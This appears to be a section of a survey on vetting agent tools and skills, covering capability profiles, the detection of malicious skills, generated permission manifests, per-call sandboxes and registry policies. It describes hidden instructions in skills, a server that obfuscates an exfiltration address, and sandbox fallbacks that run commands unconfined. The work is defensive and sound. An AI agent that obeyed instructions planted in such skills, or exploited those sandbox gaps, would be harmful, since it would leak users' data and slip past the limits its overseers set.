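No published study appears to have compared how people choose agent tools with and without a capability profile. Pandey and colleagues list this as an open question and also want to know how profiles compare with repeated permission prompts. Tests of permission systems have not examined this either. Bühler and colleagues had one tester grant the permissions, and Pan and colleagues automatically approved every permission a skill declared.

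The evidence for automated verdicts is better. *The Devil Wears Markdown* tested a system of language models on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills, varying only the evidence the system received. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, with a maximum of 1.

| Evidence given to the system | F1 | Malicious skills found (of 80) | False alarms (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The skill's content | 0.70 | 54 | 21 |
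| Content and static findings | 0.50 | 28 | 3 |
| Content and runtime findings | 0.85 | 63 | 5 |
| Content and both kinds of findings | 0.89 | 68 | 5 |

Runtime findings helped the system catch more malicious skills with far fewer false alarms. Static findings alone made it too cautious about calling anything malicious, but they came from general-purpose pattern rules, so this result is weak evidence about an analysis that traces a tool's effects through its code. Adding static findings to runtime findings helped the system catch five more malicious skills without missing any it had caught before. If the two setups were equally good, all five differences would still favor the same setup about one time in sixteen.

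The benefit of runtime data is probably smaller than it appears in the table. Claude Opus 4.8 ran the skills in the sandbox, skipped unsafe instructions and recorded what it had skipped. The system that gave the verdicts used other models, so part of the improvement may come from having a second model read the skill. In addition, half of the malicious skills in the full collection came from a benchmark that accepts generated samples only if their harmful behaviour appears in a sandbox, which favours runtime data. Finally, each skill ran only once.

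Liu and colleagues confirmed only 157 of their 4,287 candidate skills from public registries as malicious. A registry that removed every candidate on static evidence alone would have removed about 26 unconfirmed skills for each confirmed one.

The researchers confirmed a skill as malicious only if it did something incriminating in the sandbox, which left 4,130 candidates unconfirmed. Two researchers examined 413 of these and found that 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired within the 60-second limit. Another 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions, which would be about 80 skills across all the unconfirmed candidates. A suspicious skill therefore belongs under "investigate" rather than "accept", even if its sandbox run was clean.

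These studies make it plausible that a person would also judge tools better with runtime evidence. But they test whether a system can recognise malware, whereas most adoption decisions concern harmless tools with a lot of access.

### Turning a profile into limits

To restrict a tool, someone has to translate its profile into settings that a program can enforce. The scanner in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* gives written advice for each capability it detects. For file access, it recommends mounting only the folders the tool needs, preferably as read-only. For command execution, it recommends a container option that stops programs from gaining extra privileges. The paper describes this advice as hard-coded and generic, and the scanner does not produce configuration files that a reviewer could use directly.

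The paper also suggests using the scanner as an automatic gate that rejects new code with a "critical" risk level. This threshold would be far too lenient, because none of the nine deliberately vulnerable servers in the paper's test reached "critical" in either the static scan or the sandbox run. The gate would have let all of them through. A rule about a specific capability, such as rejecting any new shell access, would be easier to justify than one based on a total score.

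AgentBound uses a server's code and documentation to generate limits on what the server can access. One language model drafts five lists of capabilities, and a stronger model merges them into a manifest. When the server starts, the user narrows each broad entry to particular folders, variables or web addresses. A container blocks access to everything else and adds at most a few hundred milliseconds to the server's startup time.

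Bühler and colleagues tested this on a Google Maps server that secretly assembled a different web address from numeric character codes, so a text search of the source would not find it. The container blocked the connection because it allowed only the real Google Maps host.

The paper reports 80.9% accuracy for the generated manifests, but this estimate is uncertain. The researchers sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers, and 74% did not reply. The reported percentages correspond to 17 acceptances, four rejections and four open discussions. The 80.9% is 17 out of 21, excluding the open discussions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 92%. Developers who replied may also differ from those who did not.

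Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, and the generated manifests matched exactly for 28 of them. Most of the other 20 differed by a single capability. If a manifest omits a capability, the server fails in a way the user is likely to notice, while an unnecessary entry leaves access open with no visible sign. The paper describes most of the errors as omissions, but the precision it reports (0.94) is lower than the recall (0.96), which would normally indicate more unnecessary entries than omissions.

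SkillGuard checks a skill's manifest whenever the agent calls a tool. Pan and colleagues tested it with 50 skills and three agents. The attack success rate fell from 35.3% to 20.7% when the malicious instructions blended in with the skill, and from 36.7% to 18.0% when they were obvious. Agents also completed fewer legitimate tasks, with the completion rate falling from 87.1% to 80.6%. One agent, Codex CLI, accounted for the whole decline, dropping from 97.6% to 78.0%.

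Two of the researchers wrote these manifests by hand, using the safe version of each skill. A reviewer normally has only the version on offer. If that version already contains an attack, a manifest generated from it could include the permissions the attack requires.

Limits on a tool can also come from test runs. In *Mining Sandboxes* (2016), Jamrozik and colleagues proposed blocking any behavior that did not appear during testing. If a tool never read the user's login keys in testing, a rule based on that record can prevent it from reading them later, even though the record alone cannot prove that it never would.

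But such a rule also blocks legitimate actions that nobody tested. A policy copied from SandScope's deeper test would cut off the network for all 14 repositories that declared egress but showed none in the test. For `write_file`, it would allow writing only to `notes.txt`, so the reviewer would have to extend it to the whole workspace. It would also allow the metrics message, which did appear in testing, so the reviewer would have to remove that permission.

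### Confining each call

A limit set when the user adopts a tool stays the same for every task. Adam and colleagues argue that many decisions should not be fixed this way, because an action that is fine in one task can be harmful in another.

In this design, a policy engine in the application checks each call against the tool's static synopsis and a policy for the current request. If the call is acceptable, the engine sends specific limits along with it, and small sandboxes inside the tool's code enforce them. The static analysis also checks that the code uses these sandboxes wherever required and does not alter the limits it receives.

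The researchers' test of four setups, mentioned earlier, used three scenarios, each with an intended version and a harmful one:

- **Settings file:** The agent saves an API key in the project folder and adds instructions to `~/.bashrc`. In the harmful version, it guesses the wrong folder for the key.
- **Sensitive code:** A developer uses one server for both an open-source library and a company's private application. In the harmful version, the server also sends undisclosed metrics.
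- **Publishing:** The agent copies a settings file into a project and later publishes the project on GitHub. In the harmful version, the file contains an API key.

| Protection | Settings file | Sensitive code | Publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Allowed both versions | Allowed both versions | Allowed both versions |
| One sandbox with a fixed policy | Blocked both versions | Allowed both versions | Allowed both versions |
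| Static analysis only | Blocked both versions | Blocked only the harmful one | Blocked only the harmful one |
| Static analysis and per-call sandboxes | Blocked only the harmful one | Blocked only the harmful one | Blocked only the harmful one |

The fixed sandbox did not separate the two versions in any of the scenarios. A stricter sandbox could have blocked all network access, but then the agent could not have published anything.

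The researchers demonstrated this in three scenarios by replaying recorded sessions, and they assumed that a suitable policy was available for each request. Writing that policy may be the hardest part in practice, since something has to recognise which files are sensitive. The tool's developer also has to add the sandboxes, so a user cannot apply the method to an unmodified third-party tool.

Per-call confinement still depends on a form of profiling, because the policy engine needs the synopsis to determine what a tool might do. When adopting a tool, a user could use its profile to set a limit for every call, such as no access to login keys, and let the application restrict individual calls further where the tool supports this.

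### What registries and applications require

Skill marketplaces still focus on finding malicious skills. In October 2026, Pandey and colleagues reported, based on the marketplaces' documentation, that skillsmp scans skills automatically at installation, while ClawHub documents no mandatory review before publication. They did not test how well either approach works. Neither approach provides a published description of what each skill can access.

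When Liu and colleagues collected skills in January 2026, they found that the registries skillsmp and skills.rest mainly indexed public code repositories without central vetting. However, the registries removed all 157 skills that the researchers identified as malicious and reported.

Many agent applications also leave the decision to the user. According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, in late 2025 most lacked an easy way to limit an agent to a safe subset of a server's tools. This matters for large servers such as GitHub's official one, which offered more than 90 tools.

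According to Anthropic's documentation from mid-2026, Claude Code lets users control tools through permission rules, which the application checks before it runs any tool, including MCP tools. If its sandbox for shell commands cannot start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs the commands without the sandbox.

An organisation can change that default so that Claude Code refuses to start without the sandbox. It can also prevent developers from adding network domains or readable folders to the approved lists, but it has no equivalent way to stop them from adding to the list of commands that run outside the sandbox.
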